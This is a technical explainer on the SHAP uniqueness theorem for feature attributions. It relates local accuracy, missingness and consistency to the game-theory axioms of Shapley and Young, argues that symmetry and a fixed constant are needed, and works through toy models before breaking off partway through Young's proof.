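# Local accuracy, missingness and consistency in the SHAP uniqueness theorem

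## What does the SHAP uniqueness theorem claim?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining single outputs of a machine-learning model. It splits an output into one number per input feature, representing that feature's contribution, which can be negative. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington introduced it in 2017. Their paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar when van Batenburg (2025) looked it up, according to *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a mathematics thesis from the University of Amsterdam.

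There are many ways to divide a model's output among its input features. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee claimed that only one of them, the Shapley value, has three properties they called local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Lloyd Shapley devised this value in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. The theorem is part of SHAP's appeal because, if it holds, anyone who wants all three properties must use the Shapley value. As printed, it does not quite hold, but adding a fourth property, symmetry, repairs it.

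### Credit for a prediction

Here, a model is any function $f$ that takes an input $x$ with several features and returns a number $f(x)$, such as the probability that a loan will go bad. A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, meant to show which features mattered to $f(x)$ and by how much. Sarpong and Commey (2026) set up the problem this way in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of feature attribution methods. The attributions discussed here are local, which means that they apply to one prediction and each input gets its own list.

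Crediting a feature means comparing its presence with its absence, and someone has to choose what counts as absence. This applies even to a linear model, $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, where the obvious credit for feature $i$ is the amount it adds to the output, $\beta_ix_i$. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a review that Lundberg and Lee co-wrote, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out that this credit implicitly compares the input with one in which feature $i$ is zero. Their example is a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. When men are coded as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. When men are coded as 1 and the model is rewritten to give exactly the same outputs, his gender gets −10, because zero now means something different.

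Interaction between features is the other difficulty. Lundberg and Lee have a neat toy case of it, a "sickness score" that they used in a study of how people share out credit. A patient may have a fever, a cough, both or neither:

| Symptoms | Sickness score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| fever only | 5 |
| cough only | 5 |
| fever and cough | 2 |

For the patient with both symptoms, an attribution must assign fever a share of the score of 2. Adding fever to a patient with no symptoms raises the score by 5, but adding it to a patient who already has a cough lowers the score from 5 to 2, a change of −3. The same is true of cough, with the roles swapped. Both 5 and −3 are correct values for fever's effect on the score, and the attribution has to reduce them to one number.

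### Simplified inputs and the function on subsets

Lundberg and Lee define a *simplified input* as a vector of $M$ zeros and ones, in which a 1 in position $i$ means that feature $i$ is present and a 0 means that it is absent. The simplified input for the data point being explained is $x'$, and $z'$ stands for an arbitrary simplified input. Usually $x'$ is all ones, but the definitions allow zeros, for instance where a failed measurement left a value missing. A feature can be more than a single column of the data. In an image, it might be a patch of pixels.

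The model takes real inputs, so a mapping $h_x$ must turn each simplified input into a real one. The mapping is specific to the input $x$, and the only firm requirement on it is $h_x(x')=x$. For text, Lundberg and Lee describe a mapping that keeps a word's count where the entry is 1 and sets it to zero where the entry is 0. For images, a 1 leaves a patch unchanged and a 0 replaces it with an average of the neighbouring pixels, though van Batenburg's example paints the patch black. For the sickness score, $h_x$ can remove the symptom.

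Put the mapping and the model together and the result is

$$f_x(z')=f(h_x(z')).$$

A vector of zeros and ones represents a subset of the features, so $f_x$ is a function on subsets, and we write $f_x(S)$ for its output when exactly the features in $S$ are present. For the patient with both symptoms, the table above gives every value of $f_x$: $f_x(\varnothing)=0$, $f_x(\{\text{fever}\})=f_x(\{\text{cough}\})=5$ and $f_x(\{\text{fever},\text{cough}\})=2$.

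The theorem involves the model only through $f_x$, and the same model can have many different functions $f_x$. Fisher notes in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a critical comment on the theorem, that the requirement $h_x(x')=x$ fixes only one value, $f_x(x')=f(x)$, and restricts the others only to the range of outputs the model can produce. Chen and colleagues describe the usual ways to set these other values. One is to give absent features their values from a baseline input. Another is to average the model's output over replacement values drawn from the data, either ignoring the features that are present or conditioning on them. These two kinds of averaging generally give different attributions when features are correlated.

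For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee chose the conditional version, $f_x(S)=E[f(z)\mid z_S]$, which is the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the features as independent. The uniqueness theorem does not depend on this choice, but it applies only to how credit is divided once $h_x$ is fixed. The sickness score makes a good running example partly because there is nothing to estimate.

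### The Shapley value

The *marginal contribution* of feature $i$ to a subset $S$ of the other features is the change in $f_x$ when $i$ joins $S$, $f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)$. Chen and colleagues explain this with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. An employee's marginal contribution to a group is the extra profit when she joins it, which may be large for one group and small for another.

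Shapley's recipe is to imagine the players (here, the features) arriving one at a time, to note each one's marginal contribution on arrival, and to average over every possible order of arrival, each order counting equally. The sickness score has two orders:

| Order of arrival | Fever's contribution | Cough's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| fever, then cough | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| cough, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
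| average | 1 | 1 |

So the Shapley values are 1 for fever and 1 for cough. Each value is an average over the orders, so it can be 1 even though neither symptom ever changes the score by 1. The two values sum to 2, the patient's score. They would add up correctly for any other model too. Within one order, the contributions are successive steps from $f_x(\varnothing)$ to $f_x(x')$, so they sum to the difference between the two. Every order has this same total, so the averages do too.

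Going through all the orders quickly becomes tedious, and there is a formula that groups them by which features arrive before $i$. Let $P$ be the set of features present in $x'$ and $k$ the number of them. For a feature $i$ in $P$,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\bigr],$$

and a feature outside $P$ gets zero. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the members of $S$ come first (in whatever sequence), then $i$, then everything else.

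With two features both fractions are 1/2, which hides the fact that the weights are usually unequal. With three features they are 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. Fisher has an invented example of this size, in which an analyst estimates the probability that a health worker has COVID-19 from three facts: no dry cough, a fever, and a positive swab. The estimate is 0.10 before any of the facts are in and 0.98 when all of them are. Learning of the fever first raises it by 0.10. Learning of the fever when only the lack of a cough is known also raises it by 0.10 (from 0.05 to 0.15); after the swab alone the rise is 0.03, and after both it is 0.05. The Shapley value of the fever is therefore

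$$\tfrac13(0.10)+\tfrac16(0.10)+\tfrac16(0.03)+\tfrac13(0.05)\approx 0.072.$$

The same calculation gives about 0.842 for the swab and −0.033 for the absence of a cough. Apart from rounding, the three values sum to 0.88, the difference between 0.10 and 0.98.

The formula printed as Equation 8 in Lundberg and Lee's paper has an index error. Its weight fits the subset before feature $i$ is added, but its difference is written for the subset after. Fisher says Lundberg and Lee acknowledge this in their errata document. The equation also has $M$ in place of $k$. The two are equal when every feature is present but differ when one is absent. Van Batenburg works through a case with three features, one of them absent, in which the printed formula yields attributions that sum to 1 for an output of 2.

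### Definition 1 and the three properties

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model in its own right, an *explanation model* $g$ that takes simplified inputs. Their Definition 1 picks out the explanation models that are linear in the zeros and ones:

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_iz'_i,$$

where the $\phi$'s are real numbers. An *additive feature attribution method* is one whose explanations have this form, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present.

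This class is large because any $M+1$ real numbers define a $g$, however badly it describes the model. Lundberg and Lee counted six existing methods in the class, three of which already used Shapley values in some way. The others were LIME, which fits a simple linear model to $f$ near $x$, and two methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which trace an output back through the layers to the inputs.

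For the sickness score, the Shapley values give the explanation model $g(z')=z'_{\text{fever}}+z'_{\text{cough}}$. It approximates the score poorly: for fever alone, $g$ is 1, while the actual score is 5. But no additive formula could match all four rows of the table. If it starts at 0 and each symptom adds 5, it must give 10 for both symptoms, while the actual score is 2. Any additive explanation of a model with interactions will be wrong for some combination of features. The three properties restrict which errors are allowed and how the $\phi$'s may vary from one model to the next.

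Local accuracy (Property 1) is the condition that $g$ be right about the input under explanation:

$$f(x)=g(x')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_ix'_i,\qquad\text{where }\phi_0=f_x(\varnothing).$$

In other words, the constant and the attributions of the present features sum to the model's output, and the constant is the output with every feature switched off. An earlier preprint of the paper omits the second condition from its statement of the property, but the theorem needs it. If the constant were free, one could set $\phi_0=f(x)$ and give every feature an attribution of 0, for every model and every input. This explanation would also have all three properties, so uniqueness would fail.

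Missingness (Property 2) is short:

$$x'_i=0\;\Longrightarrow\;\phi_i=0.$$

Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input being explained gets no credit. This has no effect for the patient with both symptoms, because nothing is absent. It does constrain the credit for a patient whose simplified input has a 1 for fever and a 0 for cough. Cough gets 0 by missingness, and because the constant is also 0, fever must get the whole score of 5 by local accuracy.

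Consistency (Property 3) is the one that needs most care, because it compares two models. Write $\Delta_i(S)$ for the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a subset $S$ of the other features in a model $f$, and $\Delta'_i(S)$ for the same quantity in a second model $f'$. Then

$$\text{if }\;\Delta'_i(S)\ge\Delta_i(S)\;\text{ for every such }S,\quad\text{then }\;\phi_i(f',x)\ge\phi_i(f,x).$$

If every marginal contribution of feature $i$ is at least as large in $f'$ as in $f$, its attribution must be at least as large too. Lundberg and Lee state the condition using simplified inputs, comparing the output at each $z'$ with the output after the $i$-th entry is set to 0. The two versions are equivalent because when the entry is already 0, the difference is 0 in both models.

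Suppose a revised sickness score gives a patient with both symptoms 4 instead of 2 and is otherwise unchanged. Fever's marginal contributions change from 5 and −3 to 5 and −1. Neither has fallen, so under consistency fever's attribution must not fall. Its Shapley value rises from 1 to 2, which meets this requirement.

### Theorem 1

In Theorem 1, Lundberg and Lee claim that, for a fixed $h_x$, exactly one explanation model of the form in Definition 1 has Properties 1, 2 and 3, and that its $\phi_i$ are the Shapley values. "Explanation model" has to mean a rule that produces a set of $\phi_i$ for any model it is applied to, because consistency cannot apply to a single set of numbers for a single model.

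The claim has two halves. The first, that Shapley values have the three properties, is easy to check. They sum correctly, as above, and absent features get zero. They are consistent because each value is a weighted average of marginal contributions with positive weights, so if no contribution falls, the average cannot fall.

The other half of the claim is that no other attributions have all three properties, which is much less obvious. Local accuracy applied to the sickness score gives $\phi_0=0$ and $\phi_{\text{fever}}+\phi_{\text{cough}}=2$. Missingness adds no further constraint. That leaves infinitely many candidates, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). If the theorem is right, consistency has to eliminate all of them except (1, 1), and it can only do this indirectly, by connecting this model's attributions with those of other models.

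Consistency can eliminate some rules. One example is the rule that splits $f(x)-f_x(\varnothing)$ equally among the features that are present. It always satisfies local accuracy, and on the sickness score it gives 1 and 1, the same as the Shapley values. If the score changes so that cough alone gives 3 and both symptoms together give 0, while fever alone still gives 5, fever's marginal contributions remain 5 on its own and −3 when added to cough. Consistency, applied in both directions, then requires fever's attribution to stay the same, but the equal split lowers it from 1 to 0. The Shapley values for the new score are 1 for fever and −1 for cough. A rule can therefore agree with the Shapley value on one model and still violate consistency when a second model is considered. The theorem holds only if every rule other than the Shapley value fails in some similar way.

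Lundberg and Lee wrote that the theorem implies that "methods not based on Shapley values violate local accuracy and/or consistency". (They took missingness to hold already for all six methods they discussed.) They saw the theorem as a strong reason for every additive method to adopt SHAP values, and they modified LIME and DeepLIFT accordingly.

Lundberg and Lee relied on a 1985 proof by H. Peyton Young that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game that satisfies three axioms. Two of these resemble local accuracy and consistency. The third, symmetry, requires that two features with equal marginal contributions to every subset of the others get equal attributions. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of their theorem, describing it as "a final property that we show to be redundant in this setting", and gave the argument in a supplement. Later sections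 test both this claim of redundancy and their conclusion about rival methods.

The first form of the idea appears in a workshop paper by Lundberg and Lee (2016), *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. They called their attributions "expectation Shapley values" and justified them by three assumptions from game theory: efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity. They credited Young with the proof that only the Shapley values satisfy all three. In the 2017 paper, efficiency became local accuracy and monotonicity became consistency. Lundberg and Lee also added missingness and dropped symmetry.

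Other researchers have copied the 2017 version of the list. An appendix to *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates the theorem with the three properties in their original form, and Sarpong and Commey stated it the same way in July 2026, for a fixed choice of $f_x$ and without symmetry.

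## How do the three properties correspond to the axioms of game theory?

A cooperative game is a function $v$ that assigns to every group of players the amount the group can earn by working together, with $v(\varnothing)=0$ for the empty group. An allocation rule takes a game and returns a payoff for each player. Shapley and Young chose different sets of conditions that a reasonable rule should meet, and each proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets his set. Lundberg and Lee adapted Young's conditions.

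### Two lists of axioms

Shapley published three axioms in 1953. Textbooks usually list four, because they split the one that covered both efficiency and null players. Let $N$ be the set of all players and $\phi_i(v)$ the payoff of player $i$ in the game $v$.

- *Efficiency*: the payoffs sum to what all the players earn together, $\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(v)=v(N)$.
- *Symmetry*: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every group $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$. In other words, two interchangeable players get the same payoff.
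- *Null player*: a player whose marginal contributions are all zero gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if the same players take part in two games $v$ and $w$, each player's payoff in the combined game is the sum of the separate payoffs, $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$.

Additivity is harder to defend on grounds of fairness than the other three axioms, since the two games may have nothing to do with each other. But it is very convenient, because many popular models are ensembles that add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives a fast way to compute Shapley values for one tree and extends it to ensembles by summing over the trees, a step that relies on additivity even though additivity is not among the three SHAP properties.

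Young's list of 1985 has only three axioms. He kept efficiency and symmetry and put a single new axiom in place of the other two. This is *strong monotonicity*, which concerns two games $v$ and $w$ with the same players:

$$\text{if }\;v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\ge w(S\cup\{i\})-w(S)\;\text{ for every }S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\},\quad\text{then }\;\phi_i(v)\ge\phi_i(w).$$

In the company whose profit depends on who comes to work, strong monotonicity rules out a pay cut for an employee if her contribution to every possible team rises or stays the same. This holds whatever happens to her colleagues, even if one of them becomes ten times as productive.

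Symmetry here means that interchangeable players receive equal payoffs. Young's theorem needs only this condition, which is also the version Lundberg and Lee discuss in their supplement. Van Batenburg states the theorem with a stronger condition, anonymity, under which renaming the players only renames the payoffs. Anonymity implies symmetry because swapping the names of two interchangeable players gives back the same game, so their payoffs must be equal. The converse fails. For example, a rule could use the Shapley value whenever a game has a pair of interchangeable players and otherwise give everything to player 1. This rule satisfies symmetry but not anonymity, because it depends on who is player 1.

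### Turning a model into a game

The function $f_x$ is almost a game already, but its value for the empty subset is usually not zero. (A loan model has some output even when every feature is absent.) The remedy is to subtract that value everywhere:

$$v(S)=f_x(S)-f_x(\varnothing).$$

Subtracting $f_x(\varnothing)$ makes $v(\varnothing)=0$ but leaves every marginal contribution unchanged, because the constant cancels in each difference. The Shapley values of $v$ and $f_x$ are therefore the same. In Fisher's COVID-19 example, the three facts together raise the estimate by 0.88 from an initial 0.10. The Shapley values divide the 0.88 among the facts, and the 0.10 is not attributed to any of them.

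The players have to be the features present in $x'$, not all $M$ features. Van Batenburg shows why with a two-feature example in which feature 1 is present and feature 2 is absent. The model outputs 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 2 with both. The two features are interchangeable, so if symmetry covers absent features, they must get equal attributions. Missingness makes feature 2's attribution 0, so feature 1's must be 0 too. But the output to explain is 1 and the constant is 0, so local accuracy requires the attributions to sum to 1. No attribution method can therefore satisfy all three conditions when symmetry covers absent features. Van Batenburg applies symmetry only to present features and restricts the condition in consistency to subsets of present features. Neither restriction matters when every feature is present, which is the usual case.

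Young's theorem concerns all games, so applying it to models also requires finding a model for every game. Given a game $v$, Van Batenburg defines a model that outputs $v(S)$ at the input that $h_x$ produces for the subset $S$, and 0 at every other input. Nobody would train this function, but it counts as a model because a model here is any function from inputs to numbers.

The construction works only if $h_x$ maps different simplified inputs to different real inputs. Van Batenburg considers this a mild assumption, and it usually is, but it can fail in ordinary cases. For example, if $h_x$ replaces absent image patches with black and one patch is already black, removing that patch changes nothing. The patch is then a null player in every model, so no model corresponds to a game in which it contributes something.

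### The correspondence

The properties and axioms now line up as follows.

| SHAP property | Nearest axiom | In Shapley's list? | In Young's list? | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | Efficiency | yes | yes | Equivalent if $\phi_0=f_x(\varnothing)$ |
| Consistency | Strong monotonicity | no | yes | The same condition, for games that come from models |
| Missingness | Null player | yes | no | Loose |
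| none | Symmetry | yes | yes | No counterpart in Theorem 1 |
| none | Additivity | yes | no | No counterpart, and Young does not need one |

Missingness resembles the null-player axiom in that both give some features zero, but missingness applies to features absent from $x'$, while the null-player axiom applies to features that never change the output. When the players are the present features, an absent feature is not a player. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) calls missingness "a trivial property" because all earlier explanation methods satisfy it.

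The gap in the fourth row is more serious. Theorem 1 has no counterpart to symmetry, the only axiom besides efficiency that appears in both lists. Lundberg and Lee called symmetry redundant because they thought consistency implied it.

### Local accuracy and the constant

Moving the constant $\phi_0=f_x(\varnothing)$ to the other side of the local accuracy equation gives

$$\sum_{i\in P}\phi_i=f(x)-f_x(\varnothing)=v(P),$$

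which is efficiency for the game on the present features. Van Batenburg proves the equivalence in both directions.

This works only if the constant is fixed, the condition missing from the preprint. Lundberg and Lee include it in the conference proceedings, but only in the sentence below the equation, where it is easy to miss.

Besides putting the whole output into the constant, another way to exploit the omission is to start from the Shapley values, add 1 to the attribution of each present feature, and subtract the number of present features from the constant. For the patient with both symptoms in the sickness score, fever and cough then get 2 each instead of 1, and the constant is −2 instead of 0. The total is still 2, so the equation in Property 1 holds. Absent features still get zero, as missingness requires. Consistency still holds because adding the same number to a feature's attribution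 in both models cannot reverse an inequality between them, and symmetry still holds because equal attributions stay equal.

Adding 7 or −0.3 instead of 1 would also work, so infinitely many rules have all three properties as the preprint states them. Adding symmetry as a fourth property would not rule these rules out. The rule that adds 1 even gives a credit of 1 to a feature that the model ignores, which shows that the theorem's uniqueness result depends heavily on fixing the constant.

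This was surely a slip, because Lundberg and Lee do impose $\phi_0=f_x(\varnothing)$ elsewhere in the same preprint, where they show how to compute Shapley values by weighted regression. Lundberg and colleagues repeat the slip in the 2018 paper on trees, where they describe local accuracy only as the requirement that the attributions sum to the output, although they use the right constant in their worked example. A restatement of the theorem should include the condition explicitly.

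### Consistency and strong monotonicity

Consistency matches strong monotonicity much more closely. If we turn two models $f$ and $f'$ into games using the same input $x$ and the same mapping $h_x$, the two conditions have identical hypotheses and identical conclusions. As before, van Batenburg proves the equivalence with the conditions restricted to present features.

Consistency compares attributions from different models for the same $x$ and the same $h_x$. It does not determine how the attributions for one patient should compare with those for another, or how they should change when an analyst keeps the model but replaces absent features with averages instead of zeros.

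Consistency implies that a feature's attribution can depend on the model only through that feature's own marginal contributions. If feature $i$ has the same marginal contributions in $f$ and $f'$, the consistency condition applies in both directions, so the two attributions must be equal.

If a developer adds a term to the model that does not involve fever, fever's marginal contributions stay the same, so its attribution must also stay the same, however large the new term is. Adding a constant to every output also leaves fever's attribution unchanged. Two models that give the same outputs for all the simplified inputs must get the same attributions, even if one is a neural network and the other a lookup table, because each feature's marginal contributions are the same in both.

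In other respects consistency is weaker than it sounds. Informally, Lundberg and Lee say that a feature's attribution should not fall when its contribution grows. The formal version applies only when *every* marginal contribution is at least as large as before. If fever's effect on an otherwise healthy patient rises from 5 to 6 while its effect on a patient with a cough falls from −3 to −8, the condition does not apply, and fever's Shapley value falls from 1 to −1.

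The consistency condition compares signed contributions, not their magnitudes. If a feature used to lower the output by 10 in every case and now lowers it by 1, its marginal contributions have increased from −10 to −1, so its attribution must not fall, although most people would say the feature had become less important. Calling these attributions "importance" can therefore mislead readers.

In game theory, "consistency" usually refers to a different property from the one in the SHAP theorem. The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell used the word in 1989 for a condition on *reduced games*. In a reduced game, some players have taken their payoffs and left, and the others play among themselves. A group in this smaller game is worth what it could earn together with the players who left, minus what the payoff rule would give those players if they and the group were the only participants.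 A rule is consistent in this sense if everyone who stays gets the same payoff in the smaller game as in the original.

Hart and Mas-Colell's consistency condition compares games with different sets of players, whereas Property 3 compares two games with the same players. The Shapley value satisfies both, and Hart and Mas-Colell proved that it is the only value that satisfies their condition together with a condition on two-player games. In game theory, Property 3 is known as strong monotonicity.

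### What a violation looks like

Lundberg and colleagues illustrated inconsistency in 2018 with two small decision trees that predict a disease score from fever and cough. This score is different from the sickness score used earlier. Model A gives 80 to a patient with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. Model B adds 10 to these scores whenever the patient has a cough, so a cough alone gives 10 and both symptoms give 90. Model A splits on fever first, while Model B splits on cough first because cough is the more informative feature for predicting its scores.

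The patient to be explained has both symptoms. An absent feature is one whose value is unknown, and $f_x(S)$ is the average score given the features in $S$. A quarter of the data falls in each of the four leaves, which makes the averages easy to work out:

| Known features | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 25 |
| fever | 40 | 45 |
| cough | 40 | 50 |
| fever and cough | 80 | 90 |

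In Model A, cough contributes 20 on its own and 40 after fever. In Model B, it contributes 25 and 45. Both contributions are larger in Model B, so by consistency cough's attribution must be at least as high there as in Model A. Fever contributes 20 on its own and 40 after cough in both models, so its attribution must be the same in both.

There are three older methods for comparison. *Gain*, the classic measure of a feature's importance in a tree, is the total reduction in prediction error from all the splits on that feature. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, measures it as the reduction in mean squared error. In Model A, the error is 1200 before any split, 800 after the split on fever and 0 after the splits on cough, so fever gets 400 and cough 800. *Split count* is the number of splits that use a feature.

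The third method comes from a 2014 blog post by Ando Saabas, and unlike the other two it explains single predictions. It follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the average score to the feature at that split. The path in tree A goes from 20 to 40 at the split on fever and from 40 to 80 at the split on cough. In tree B it goes from 25 to 50 on cough and from 50 to 90 on fever. Working everything out from the leaves gives:

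| Method | Fever in A | Cough in A | Fever in B | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| SHAP, average size over all four cases | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Cough matters more in Model B, yet all three older methods give it less credit there. The Saabas method lowers cough's credit from 40 to 25 and doubles fever's, although none of fever's marginal contributions has changed. Cough's SHAP value rises from 30 to 35 and fever's stays at 30, as consistency requires.

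Only the Saabas row strictly violates Property 3. Gain and split count summarise a whole dataset rather than attribute a single prediction, so Lundberg and colleagues are using the word loosely when they call them inconsistent. The Saabas violation mattered in practice because, according to Lundberg and Lee, Saabas was the method that XGBoost, a widely used package for building tree ensembles, offered in 2017 for explaining individual predictions.

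The Saabas method can also give different attributions for the same function, depending on how the tree is arranged. If someone rebuilds Model A with cough at the top, every patient gets the same score, but fever's credit goes from 20 to 40 and cough's from 40 to 20. The effect can be extreme in larger trees. If a tree checks for ten independent symptoms, each present in half of all patients, and gives a positive score only to those who have all ten, then each split on the path gets twice the credit of the one above it, and the last symptom gets 512 times as much as the first. Lundberg and colleagues found this bias against features near the root in 2019 and blamed both the bias and the inconsistency on the method's failure to average over all orders of adding features. The Saabas values use only one order, the order of the splits on the path.

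This explanation is right about the bias but not quite right about the inconsistency. Suppose we use the same order for both models, with fever always first. Cough then gets 40 in Model A and 45 in Model B, while fever gets 20 in both. If cough is always first, it gets 20 in Model A and 25 in Model B, while fever gets 40 in both. Neither order violates consistency here. The Saabas values violate it because the order also reverses between Model A and Model B. Averaging over all orders removes this dependence on the tree, but so would using one fixed order. Unlike either fixed order, the average also satisfies symmetry, giving fever and cough equal credit in Model A, where they are interchangeable.

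Lundberg and colleagues also used the trees to argue that without consistency, nobody can reliably compare the attributions of two features. In Model B, cough has a larger impact than fever, yet the Saabas method gives it less credit. This argument also needs symmetry, because Property 3 compares one feature across two models, not two features within one model. A rule that always adds cough first gives the same attributions as the Saabas method in Model B, 40 for fever and 25 for cough, even though, as we have just seen, such a rule can treat the change from A to B consistently.

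A third model connects the two kinds of comparison. It has the same averages as Model B, except that the value for cough alone is 45 instead of 50. Fever and cough are interchangeable in this model, so under symmetry they get equal attributions. Between this model and Model B, cough's contributions change from 20 and 45 to 25 and 45, so its attribution cannot fall. Fever's change from 20 and 45 to 20 and 40, so its attribution cannot rise. Cough must then get at least as much as fever in Model B. The argument works for any two features when one adds at least as much as the other to every subset of the remaining features, but it uses both consistency and symmetry.

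In a small user study in the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues showed tree A to 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do short online tasks. They said that a fever and a cough had raised a person's disease risk from 20 to 80, and asked the participants to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. A smaller group gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does. Lundberg and colleagues took this as support for SHAP values. But the participants saw only one model, so their answers are not evidence about consistency. For this tree, the equal split follows from efficiency and symmetry alone, so most of these people found symmetry natural, which is the axiom that Theorem 1 leaves out.

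## How does Young get from monotonicity to the Shapley value?

In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) set out to characterise the Shapley value without Shapley's additivity and null-player axioms. He started from a mild monotonicity condition due to Nimrod Megiddo. Under this condition, if a company's profit goes up on days when everyone comes to work and stays the same for every smaller team, nobody's pay should fall.

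Megiddo found in 1974 that the nucleolus, another well-known way of dividing the proceeds of a game, can violate even this condition. (To find the nucleolus, one compares what each group gets with what it could earn alone and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.) The Shapley value satisfies Megiddo's condition, but so does dividing $v(N)$ equally among all the players. Equal division is also efficient and symmetric, so efficiency, symmetry and Megiddo's condition together cannot single out the Shapley value.

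Young's strong monotonicity compares all of a player's marginal contributions. It covers Megiddo's case, in which only $v(N)$ rises, because that increases each player's marginal contribution to the group of all the others and changes no other contribution.

Even a small weakening of strong monotonicity lets other rules in. *Weak monotonicity* applies only if the total $v(N)$ does not fall either. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) quotes a theorem by Casajus and Huettner about this version. Together with efficiency and symmetry, it leaves all the mixtures $\alpha\,\mathrm{Sh}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{ED}$, where $\mathrm{Sh}$ is the Shapley value, $\mathrm{ED}$ is equal division and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. (The theorem needs at least three players.)

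The equal split of the sickness score satisfies weak monotonicity. It violated consistency in the earlier example, but the total there fell from 2 to 0, so weak monotonicity does not apply to that case.

### The proof for two features

The proof breaks a game into simple pieces. For a group $T$, the *unanimity game* $u_T$ gives 1 to every group that contains all of $T$ and 0 to every other group. As a model, it would output 1 only if all the features in $T$ are present. Shapley showed that every game is a sum of multiples of unanimity games in exactly one way. Abe and Nakada (2021), in *Potentials and Solutions of Cooperative Games*, give the formula:

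$$v=\sum_{\varnothing\neq T\subseteq N}\lambda_T\,u_T,\qquad \lambda_T=\sum_{\varnothing\neq R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v(R).$$

With two features, $v=a\,u_1+b\,u_2+c\,u_{12}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the values of features 1 and 2 alone and $c=v(\{1,2\})-a-b$ is their interaction. The sickness score is $5u_{\text{fever}}+5u_{\text{cough}}-8u_{\text{fever, cough}}$. The two symptoms together would give 10 if their effects added up, but the interaction of −8 reduces the total to 2.

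Let $\phi$ be any rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. To find feature 1's payoff, we drop the term of $v$ that does not involve it, which leaves the game $w=a\,u_1+c\,u_{12}$. In both $v$ and $w$, feature 1 contributes $a$ on its own and $a+c$ after feature 2. Because these contributions are equal, strong monotonicity applies in both directions, so $\phi_1(v)=\phi_1(w)$.

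In $w$, feature 2 contributes 0 on its own and $c$ when it joins feature 1. It makes the same contributions in the pure interaction game $c\,u_{12}$, so strong monotonicity gives $\phi_2(w)=\phi_2(c\,u_{12})$.

In the pure interaction game the two features are interchangeable. By symmetry they get equal payoffs, and by efficiency the payoffs sum to $c$, so each feature gets $c/2$. **This is the only step that uses symmetry.**

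By efficiency, the two features' values in $w$ sum to $a+c$. Feature 2 gets $c/2$, so feature 1 gets $a+c/2$ in $w$, and therefore also in $v$. The values in $v$ sum to $a+b+c$, so feature 2 gets $b+c/2$ in $v$. These are the Shapley values, which give each feature its own term and half of the interaction.

For the sickness score, with fever as feature 1, the three games are:

| Features present | Sickness score $v$ | Reduced game $w$ | Pure interaction game |
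|---|---|---|---|
| fever only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| cough only | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| fever and cough | 2 | −3 | −8 |

Cough gets −4 in the pure interaction game and therefore also in the reduced game. The reduced game has a total of −3, so fever gets −3 − (−4) = 1. Fever also gets 1 in the original game, where the total is 2, so cough gets the remaining 1.

Fever and cough are interchangeable in this score, so symmetry and efficiency would have been enough to give each of them 1. The changed score, with 5 for fever, 3 for cough and 0 for both, needs the whole argument. It equals $5u_{\text{fever}}+3u_{\text{cough}}-8u_{\text{fever, cough}}$. Dropping cough's term gives the same reduced game as before, so fever gets 1 again, and cough gets 0 − 1 = −1. The argument needs symmetry to determine how the two symptoms share the −8.

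### Any number of features

For more features, Young begins with the zero game, in which no group earns anything. All the players are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal payoffs. By efficiency these sum to zero, so each player gets zero. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in the zero game, so by strong monotonicity it also gets zero. Young derives the null-player axiom instead of assuming it, but he needs symmetry to do so.

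The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of unanimity terms in the game. Suppose the three axioms force the Shapley value in every game with fewer terms than this one, and consider a player who is missing from some of the terms. Deleting those terms doesn't change the player's marginal contributions, so by monotonicity it doesn't change the player's payoff either. The resulting game has fewer terms, so the payoff there is the player's Shapley value. The player has the same Shapley value in the original game, because the Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions.

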